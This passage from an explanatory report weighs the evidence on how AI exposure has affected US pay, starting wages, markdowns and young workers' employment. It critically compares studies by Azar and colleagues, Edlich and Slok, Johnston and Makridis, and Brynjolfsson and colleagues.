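Azar and colleagues compared occupations within the same industry in the BLS data, and within the same firm in the Revelio data. If high interest rates lead a software company to hold down everyone's pay equally, this comparison removes the effect. It doesn't remove the effect if the company holds down programmers' pay more than cleaners'.

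They therefore also compared jobs within the same occupation. An official occupation can include several more detailed jobs with different exposure scores, and firms employed different mixes of these jobs before ChatGPT. When they used only those differences, the estimated β went from −0.14 to between −0.21 and −0.26. Interest rates could explain this only if they affected closely related jobs differently, in line with the jobs' exposure to AI.

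Another problem is that exposed jobs were already getting worse before ChatGPT arrived, according to *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026). But Azar and colleagues found no systematic difference in pay trends by AI exposure from 2018 to 2022, so this problem may matter more for employment than for pay.

### How reliable are the pay data?

Revelio estimates most of the starting wages in its data. It predicts the pay for a new job from details such as the firm, job title, location and seniority, using job advertisements, salary websites, visa applications and a government survey. If a firm offers one recruit less than usual, the prediction may not change.

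Azar and colleagues repeated the analysis with pay from job advertisements, which Revelio doesn't have to impute. The estimated β shrank by a quarter, from −0.14 to −0.105, but was still statistically significant, so imputation probably didn't produce the whole result. However, the comparisons within occupations use the imputed wages. Job titles help determine both a position's imputed wage and the detailed job that gives it its exposure score, so errors in the two could be related.

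Advertised pay is hard to compare before and after ChatGPT's release because several states, including California and New York, began to require pay ranges in job advertisements around that time. The mix of jobs that list pay therefore changed.

BLS surveys employers about what they pay, but its estimates combine three years of answers. According to BLS's *Occupational Employment and Wages Technical Note*, the May 2025 figures come from six rounds of the survey between November 2022 and May 2025. BLS adjusts the older wages to May 2025 levels and fills in missing data using similar employers.

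| Pay figures for | Rounds held after ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | 1 of 6 |
| May 2024 | 3 of 6 |
| May 2025 | 5 of 6 |

The estimated gap in exposed workers' pay shrank from 6.7% in 2024 to 4.9% in 2025. If AI had caused a single drop in their pay in early 2023, the survey would have captured more of it each year, and the gap would have grown. The decrease could be chance, but it doesn't look like a growing effect. The gap in starting pay, by contrast, widened over time.

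The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) also says it does not design the survey's published figures for comparisons over time. It introduced a new method in 2021 and changed how it processes wages in 2022, the year Azar and colleagues use as their baseline. Their main evidence that the occupations were comparable is that they had similar trends before ChatGPT, but BLS did not produce all the figures behind those trends in the same way.

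The size of the fall also depends on how Azar and colleagues weight the data. To make exposed and less exposed occupations more alike, they give more weight to jobs whose exposure is unusual for their type. Without this weighting, the average fall since 2022 shrinks from 4.6% to about 1.3%, so the size of the fall is much less certain than its direction.

### Have low earners lost most?

Edlich and Slok, who work for the investment firm Apollo, used the same BLS survey but scored occupations by observed use of Claude. They classed an occupation as highly exposed if people had used Claude for at least half of its tasks, and 11 of 321 occupations met that threshold. Those 11 employ 5.8 million people and include customer service representatives, computer programmers and financial analysts.

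Their main result is that pay in these occupations fell by a total of 6.7% relative to the others after 2022, with no clear change in employment. The relative fall was 10.7% in the lowest-paid quarter of occupations and 24.3% in service occupations, with no clear effect in the highest-paid quarter.

The 6.7% estimate is probably too high, because it is much larger than the estimates Edlich and Slok got with slightly different cutoffs for high exposure. When they lowered the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.4, the fall was 1.9%. When they raised it to 0.6, the fall was 1.7% and could have been due to chance.

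Their tables suggest a reason. They give an estimate for blue-collar occupations, but none of the 11 is blue-collar, so comparing the 11 with the rest could not have produced it. If they used the exposure score itself instead, 6.7% is the gap between an occupation that scores 0 and one that scores 1. The 11 occupations average 0.63 and the others about 0.16, so the gap between them would be about 3%.

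The 24.3% figure for service workers is even weaker because it depends heavily on medical transcriptionists, who type up doctors' notes and are the only service occupation in the study that scores above 0.2. It is poor evidence about the waiters, childcare workers and police officers whom Edlich and Slok give as examples.

Edlich and Slok also don't adjust for remote work or industry, so both remote work and interest rates could explain some of their result. They compare pay from 2023 onwards with pay in 2015–2022, but wages in restaurants and other low-paid workplaces rose quickly after the pandemic. If clerical pay had already fallen behind by 2022, this comparison would count part of that as an effect of AI. In their appendix, the average real pay of customer service representatives, who make up nearly half of the 5.8 million, rose 2.6% between 2022 and 2024, compared with an average of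 0.4% across all 321 occupations.

Davis's Dallas Fed analysis, *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, found no relationship on average between AI exposure and wage growth since 2022 across 205 occupations. But the relationship varied with how much more an occupation pays experienced workers than beginners. A standard increase in exposure was associated with wage growth 0.28 percentage points lower in occupations that pay nothing extra for experience, and about 0.2 points higher in those that pay a large premium for it, such as lawyers. This supports a milder version of Edlich and Slok's claim, because low-paid jobs such as fast-food cook tend to reward experience least.

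### Higher pay in exposed industries

Johnston and Makridis (2026), in *AI, Output, and Employment*, compared industries instead of occupations. An industry employs a different mix of people in each state, so they scored each industry's exposure to AI separately by state, based on its workforce there before the pandemic. The oil industry in Texas, for example, has a different score from the one in Oklahoma. Their employment data cover more than 95% of American employers from 2017 to 2024. They adjusted for anything that affected a whole state or a whole industry in a given year.

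Makridis and Johnston measured the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to AI, roughly the difference between an average industry and one in the top sixth. According to their article about the study, this raised output by about 10% by 2024, employment by 3.9% and total pay by 4.8%. In the paper's abstract, the rise in output is 7%. Hourly wages, which they took from a Census Bureau household survey, rose by about 1%.

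Employment rose about 4% where people have to work with AI to complete tasks. Where AI can do tasks alone, employment didn't change significantly and total pay fell slightly.

The timing and size of the gains are hard to reconcile with an effect of AI. The gains began in 2021, and Johnston and Makridis attribute this timing to early business tools such as GitHub Copilot. But even in September 2023, only 3.7% of American businesses told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. Gains of 7% or 10% are far larger than the 0.29% that executives attributed to AI over three years.

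Remote work could explain some of the timing, because the pandemic shifted spending and hiring towards businesses whose staff could work from home. Within an industry, states with more programmers and office staff may have gained most from that shift, and adjusting for state and industry separately wouldn't remove the effect. The industry adjustment does account for interest rates, if they affected each industry similarly in every state.

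### Why the results differ

| Study | Who is compared | Data end | Estimated difference in pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish chatbot users and non-users | December 2024 | Between −2% and +2% |
| Azar and colleagues, all workers | More and less exposed US occupations | May 2025 | −4.9% |
| Azar and colleagues, new jobs | More and less exposed US occupations | June 2026 | −10.8% |
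| Edlich and Slok | US occupations where people use Claude more and less | May 2025 | −6.7%, but probably nearer −3% |
| Johnston and Makridis | More and less exposed US industries | 2024 | About +1% |

The estimates for occupations are relative, so they don't show whether pay rose or fell. If real pay rose 3% in the least exposed occupations, a gap of 4.9% means it fell about 2% in the most exposed. If it rose 6% in the least exposed, the same gap means it rose nearly 1% in the most exposed.

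Employers rarely cut the pay of people they already employ, but they can offer new hires less, so a fall should appear first in starting pay. Average pay can rise while starting pay falls, because having fewer beginners raises an occupation's average. Payroll data suggest that firms are hiring fewer young people in exposed occupations.

The results for industries and occupations can both be right. A software company may do well and pay more in total by adding better-paid roles, even as its programmers' wages lag. Johnston and Makridis found much larger wage gains when they included workers who moved between occupations. But *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) found that earnings also rose in highly exposed occupations, so changes in the mix of jobs don't explain every difference.

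The Danish study may also have found no effect because its data stop in 2024. The gap in American starting pay has grown since then, and AI agents can now do work that chatbots could only help with. The way Denmark sets pay could also explain some of the difference, but nobody has run the same study in the United States.

### How gains can bypass pay

An employer may not know that AI has saved a worker time. In the Danish survey, 85% of chatbot users spent at least some of the time they saved on other tasks. The extra work could help their employer, but a worwho takes it on without saying so has little evidence to offer when asking for a raise.

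AI can also make a skill less scarce. The assistant in the customer-support study let new agents match more experienced ones, which gives an employer less reason to pay extra for experience. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) found that a standard increase in a task's exposure to AI reduced relative demand for the skills used in that task by about 2%.

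AI can raise pay when it takes over only the routine part of a job. A lawyer who spends less time searching for documents can spend more time on advice that clients value.

AI skills may bring higher pay. Azar and colleagues found that people who listed generative AI skills on their profiles started new jobs at 8–9% higher pay than similar people who didn't. But starting pay was lower in groups of jobs where more staff listed such skills. AI skills may raise pay only while they are rare, though the people who list them may have earned more anyway.

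Workers often get a raise by finding, or threatening to find, another job. In Azar and colleagues' data, the share of workers who moved straight to another employer fell by about 29% in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed, while the share who left work for longer didn't clearly change. Johnston and Makridis found that exposure raised employment only in states where workers change jobs often, and raised wages less elsewhere, which also suggests that moving matters.

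Fear of job loss may have a similar effect, because people who expect to lose their jobs are less likely to press for more money. In a survey by Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026, *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*), American workers saw, on average, a 20% chance of losing their jobs to generative AI within two years.

An employer whose staff rarely leave over pay can pay them less than they are worth to the business. Economists call this wage-setting power, or monopsony, and measure it with the markdown, which is the gap between what a worker adds to revenue and what they earn, as a percentage of their pay. Under standard assumptions:

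*markdown = 1 ÷ (2 × percentage fall in departures when pay rises 1%)*

Azar and colleagues estimated that in the most exposed fifth of jobs, a 1% rise in pay reduced departures by about 5.2% before ChatGPT's release and 2.9% after it. This implies that the markdown, the gap between what workers bring in and what they are paid, rose from 9.7% to 17.0%. The table applies these figures to a worker who brings in $50 an hour.

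| | Most exposed fifth | Least exposed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Markdown before ChatGPT | 9.7% | 26.7% |
| Markdown after ChatGPT | 17.0% | 36.9% |
| Implied hourly pay | $45.58 → $42.75 | $39.47 → $36.53 |
| Change in pay | −6.2% | −7.4% |

Azar and colleagues emphasise that the markdown rose by 75% in the most exposed jobs and 38% in the least exposed. But the markdown started much lower in the most exposed jobs, so the implied fall in pay is slightly smaller there. Employers' greater power to set wages could have held down pay across office work, but it doesn't explain why the most exposed occupations fell behind the others. Weaker demand for their work is a better explanation. Azar and colleagues treat the markdowns as an illustration and acknowledge that their estimates can't separate these causes.

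### Estimates of pass-through

Johnston and Makridis provide the main American estimate of how much of a productivity gain reaches pay, but their estimate depends on how they measure the gain. They assume that workers receive 60% of an industry's output. If output rises 10%, from $100 to $110, and total pay rises 4.8%, from $60 to $62.88, workers get $2.88 of the extra $10, or about 29 cents per dollar.

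Most of that $2.88 pays for new jobs. Employment rose 3.9%, so average pay per worker rose only about 0.9%, while output per worker rose about 5.9%.

| Measure, from Johnston and Makridis's figures | Workers' part of the gain |
|---|---|
| Total pay, if output rose 10% | 29 cents per extra dollar |
| Total pay, if output rose 7% | 41 cents per extra dollar |
| Pay per worker, if output rose 10% | 9 cents per extra dollar |
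| Growth in pay per worker as a share of growth in output per worker | About 15% |

The 29 cents went to workers as a group, including people who would not otherwise have had those jobs. Someone who already had a job in the industry received much less. Makridis and Johnston also report that exposure lowered the labour share by five percentage points, but their figures imply a fall from 60% to 57.2%, which is 2.8 points, or about 5% of the original share.

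All these estimates depend on AI having caused the rise in output, which is doubtful for gains that began in 2021. They also conflict with the European company data, in which pay at firms predicted to use AI was higher by nearly as much as productivity. Neither study observed both output and pay for the same workers. Humlum and Vestergaard came closest, and they found no effect on earnings even among workers who reported substantial productivity gains from chatbots.

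## Jobs and hiring in occupations exposed to AI

Workers can miss out on a productivity gain even if nobody's pay falls. Suppose an accounting firm with 100 staff wins 10% more work. Before AI, it would have hired ten juniors at $60,000 each. Now its existing staff use AI to do the extra work for the same pay. Output per worker rises 10%, and the $600,000 the juniors would have earned goes to the firm's owners, its clients or its AI supplier.

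Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that the main white-collar industries in the US have kept raising their output since November 2022 while their employment has fallen 1.9%. Employment in other private industries grew 4.1%. These figures don't show that AI caused the decline. Young workers' employment is a better test of AI's effect, because they depend most on new openings.

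### How the 19% gap is calculated

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms that employ more than 26 million Americans. The authors followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, which gave them a sample of 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. They ranked occupations by Eloundou's AI exposure score, divided them into fifths and counted the workers by age in each fifth.

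Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew about 10% in the other three. If both groups had started at 100, they would now stand at 89 and 110:

*gap = 1 − (89 ÷ 110) = 19%*

Employment of young workers in exposed jobs is therefore 19% below what it would be if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed jobs. About half of that gap comes from growth in less exposed jobs, so the number of young workers in exposed jobs fell by less than 19%. A worker who moves from an exposed job to a less exposed one also counts twice in the gap, because the move shrinks one group and enlarges the other. If each group started with 100 workers and ten moved this way, the groups would stand at 90 and 110, and the gap would be 18% even though everyone still had a job.

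Some employment of young workers may have shifted to less exposed jobs. For every 100 young workers in the sample in 2022, 57 had exposed jobs and 43 had less exposed ones. By June 2026, about 51 had exposed jobs and 47 had less exposed ones, so growth in less exposed jobs made up for roughly two-thirds of the loss.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. Across all ages, employment rose about 4% in the most exposed fifth and 6% in the whole sample, so the payroll data show no economy-wide loss of jobs to AI.

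The gap has widened to 19%, from 15% in data up to July 2025. The study's first edition reported 13%, but that figure came from a regression that adjusted for changes at each firm, so comparing it with 19% overstates the growth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now lead with the simpler comparison. Their regressions within firms still point to a decline for young workers, but the results now depend more on how they prepare the data.

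### Fewer hires rather than more departures

A firm can shrink its junior staff without dismissing anyone. Suppose it has 100 junior workers, 30% of whom leave or are promoted each year, and it hires 30 replacements a year. If it cuts hiring to 24 a year, it will have 94 juniors after one year, about 90 after two and eventually 80.

In payroll data, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers in the most exposed jobs became less likely to leave or lose them after 2022, as did other young workers, but a gap in hiring rates opened between the two groups. Hyman and colleagues (2026) found some contrary evidence in California, where unemployment insurance claims showed signs of more layoffs among graduates in exposed jobs.

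Government records also point to a drop in hiring. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, used the Census Bureau's Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which don't record occupations, so the study compared industries within each state by their exposure to AI. In the most exposed fifth, employment of 22-to-24-year-olds fell 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because of fewer hires, while it stayed stable in less exposed industries.

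The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because it is measured against the number of young workers employed, which had fallen. In the example above, 24 hires a year is again 30% of the workforce once the firm has shrunk to 80 juniors. The hiring rate can therefore return to normal without the lost jobs coming back.

The speed of the drop in hiring is a reason to doubt that AI caused all of it. Tucker found that hiring fell immediately after ChatGPT's release, yet few businesses reported using AI even in late 2023. Employers may have hired fewer people because they expected AI to do the work later. If not, something else that started at about the same time must explain much of the early drop.

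The link between employment and how people use AI is harder to explain away. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the Anthropic Economic Index to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Claude from those where they mostly work through tasks with it. A standard increase in handing tasks over went with a 9.8% fall in employment among 22-to-25-year-olds, a 3.6% fall among those aged 26 to 30 and almost none among workers over 40. More use of Claude for working through tasks jointly went with slightly higher employment for workers over 40 and no clear change for the young. Results based on Claude's records can change with the date of the data, but later data gave a similar fall of 8.4% for the youngest group.

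Experience may protect workers because AI is better at what people learn from books than at what they learn on the job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on formal knowledge, while older workers' employment grew faster in occupations that rely on practical experience. The pattern for young workers is no longer significant after adjusting for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees.

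### What else could explain the gap

Occupations exposed to AI also differ from others in other ways. The table shows how much less young workers' employment grew in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, after different adjustments. The data come from firms that ADP has covered since 2018.

| Adjustment | Difference in employment growth, ages 22–25 (points) | Standard error |
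|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Percentage of workers with a degree | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

In reply to the payroll study, Iscenko and Curto Millet, both economists at Google, suggested interest rates as a rival explanation in *Looking for the Ladder*. Adjusting for interest rates barely changes the payroll study's estimate, partly because the jobs most sensitive to them include construction work, which has little exposure to AI. But the measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected office work. Tucker estimates that interest rates could explain up to a quarter of the relative fall in young people's employment by mid-2025.

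Remote work is a more disputed explanation. Lambert and Schindler found that accounting for it greatly weakens the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated this analysis as closely as they could on the payroll records and still found a link. Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job advertisements and identified juniors by role instead of age. Either difference could explain the conflicting results.

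Adjusting for education matters most, but it is unclear whether to do it. If AI replaces the knowledge that universities teach, adjusting for degrees removes part of AI's effect. If young graduates are struggling for another reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the adjustment is right. Among occupations where most workers have degrees, employment of young people fell in both more and less exposed jobs. Among occupations where few workers have degrees, the most exposed jobs shrank while the least exposed grew, a pattern that disrupted schooling doesn't easily explain.

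With all three adjustments, the estimate falls to 8 points and could be due to chance. A range of 8 to 18 points summarizes this comparison more fairly than either figure alone.

The two groups of occupations were also diverging before ChatGPT. Young workers in the most exposed fifth gained about 13 points on those in the least exposed fifth between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, because office work suffered less in the pandemic. They have since lost about 30 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the first 13 points of that fall only reversed the pandemic gain, which had disappeared by late 2022, and that the other 17 need another explanation. This is a good argument that the fall was more than a return to normal, but it doesn't rule out slower changes that began in the pandemic, such as remote work.

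### A smaller gap in national data

The payroll sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the comparison with the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large annual household survey. The table compares 22-to-25-year-olds in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations from 2022 to 2024.

| Difference in employment growth (points) | Payroll sample | Household survey (95% range) |
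|---|---|---|
| All industries | −13.2 | −2.2 (−5.5 to +1.1) |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 | −21.3 (−35.3 to −7.2) |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 (+10.4 to +38.6) |

The two sources give similar results for banks, consultancies and technology companies, but not for schools, hospitals and government offices. Part of the difference may come from the survey's weights, which the Census Bureau revised in 2024 to reflect better estimates of immigration. The survey's overall gap grows from 2.2 points to 4.7 when calculated from raw counts of respondents instead of weighted ones, but that is still far below 13.2.

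Young people who would once have joined a bank may have found similar work at a hospital or a small firm outside the sample. If so, the payroll study's results are accurate for the firms it covers but overstate the national loss. The survey comparison ends in 2024, so it can't show whether the gap has since widened nationally, as it has in the payroll data.

Studies of employment across all occupations show even less. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite two, Gimbel and colleagues (2025) at the Yale Budget Lab and Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025), as finding no widespread decline in exposed jobs. These findings are consistent with the payroll study. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of its sample, and 57% of them had exposed jobs in 2022. An 11% fall in those jobs is only about 0.6% of all employment, which is easy to miss in the overall mix of occupations.

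EPI's *Class of 2026* finds that 85% of young graduates work in occupations that have grown strongly, but an occupation can grow while its youngest workers lose ground, as the payroll records show. EPI's other evidence is stronger. Unemployment has also risen over three years among young people without degrees, who are less likely to have jobs exposed to AI, which suggests a wider problem than AI. EPI names a low hiring rate across the economy as a major cause.

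A general hiring freeze could also produce part of the payroll gap. People usually enter exposed jobs at 22 or later, after college, so a freeze affects that age group more in those jobs. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap among 18-to-21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree, where entry after college should matter less.

### The missing white-collar jobs

Another way to look for lost hiring is to compare current employment with what it would be if earlier growth had continued. The Burning Glass Institute, which researches the job market, did this in *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report with the non-profit RAISE US. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million it would have if employment had stayed on its 2005–2019 path.

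Earlier in 2026 the institute's chief economist, Levanon, put the number at 3 million in *Three Million Missing Jobs*. He counted jobs in finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services, and assumed that they would have kept growing at their 2015–2019 rate of 1.9% a year. The two estimates probably cover somewhat different jobs, but the choice of years also matters. The period from 2005 to 2019 includes the Great Recession, when office employers cut jobs, while growth was steady from 2015 to 2019.

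A small change in the assumed trend has a large effect after several years. Suppose an industry had 30 million jobs at the end of 2019 and 32 million in mid-2026.

| Assumed growth a year | Expected jobs in mid-2026 | "Missing" jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 32.0 million | None |
| 1.5% | 33.0 million | 1.0 million |
| 1.9% | 33.9 million | 1.9 million |

Actual employment is the same in every row. It isn't clear which trend is the right one, because nobody knows how fast these industries would have grown without AI.

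Levanon defends his trend by noting that growth was steady from 2015 to 2019 even as the Federal Reserve raised interest rates. Employment was also back on trend by late 2022 and has fallen further below it since. He rejects the idea that the gap simply reflects technology firms correcting their overhiring, because the information sector accounts for less than a tenth of it. But official statistics put many technology jobs, such as those at computer consultancies, in professional services, which accounts for about two-thirds of the gap. The late-2022 level of employment may also have been unsustainable, because it followed an unusual hiring boom.

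The report's researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic-era hiring boom may explain part of the 1.5 million. They also found that, in the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job advertisements in industries where AI use is widespread was 3–8% below its 2021–2026 average, while it hardly changed in the wider economy. The fall is modest, and the average includes the hiring boom.

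People who would otherwise have had white-collar jobs may be working elsewhere. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. If 1.5 million people had taken jobs that paid $30,000 a year less than the office jobs they would otherwise have had, workers would be losing $45 billion a year. That is about 0.15% of GDP, which is small next to the recent fall in the labour share but a large loss for those people.

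### Where the evidence on jobs and pay conflicts

The studies of occupational pay found lower pay in exposed occupations and no clear change in employment. The payroll study found little change in pay but lower employment in some age groups. The employment results differ mostly because of the ages studied. Edlich and Slok, for example, looked at workers of all ages, and the payroll study also found little change in employment in exposed jobs when it combined all age groups.

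Studies disagree about pay. Azar and colleagues found that by 2026 starting pay in the most exposed occupations had fallen well behind pay in less exposed ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no obvious link between exposure and the starting pay of young workers, and found that starting pay for older recruits rose slightly faster in exposed jobs. Firm size doesn't explain the difference, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues' payroll sample over-represents large companies, where Azar and colleagues found the largest falls.

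The payroll records are better evidence on starting salaries, because they show what firms paid, while Azar and colleagues relied mostly on estimated wages. But the records cover only base pay, so they would show no change at a bank that kept salaries the same and halved bonuses. Bonuses and shares matter most in well-paid jobs exposed to AI.

The two sources' findings are closer for people who stay in their jobs. Among workers who stayed with the same employer, real base pay grew more slowly in exposed occupations at all ages, though the difference was small compared with the gap in young people's employment.

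The Census Bureau working paper *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) suggests that studies of occupations may miss much of the harm. It grouped new graduates by college major instead of job. Among those with the most exposed majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying industries. If a computer science graduate ends up working in a shop, her low pay counts toward the results for her major in this study, whereas the payroll study counts her in a less exposed occupation, so her pay doesn't affect the figures for programmers.

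Her case would also widen the 19% gap without changing pay in exposed jobs. "Jobs, not pay" therefore fairly describes what employers have done within exposed occupations, but not what has happened to everyone who trained for them. AI may not have caused all of the graduates' losses. In *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, Hill (2026) thinks that new research on majors strengthens the case that AI played a role, but that the correction in technology hiring still matters.

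Pay within exposed jobs could also fall later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that it may have held up because employers are slow to change wages, in which case continued weak hiring should eventually hold pay down. Another explanation they suggest is that AI may be taking over some tasks that need expertise, which lowers pay, and some that don't, which raises it.
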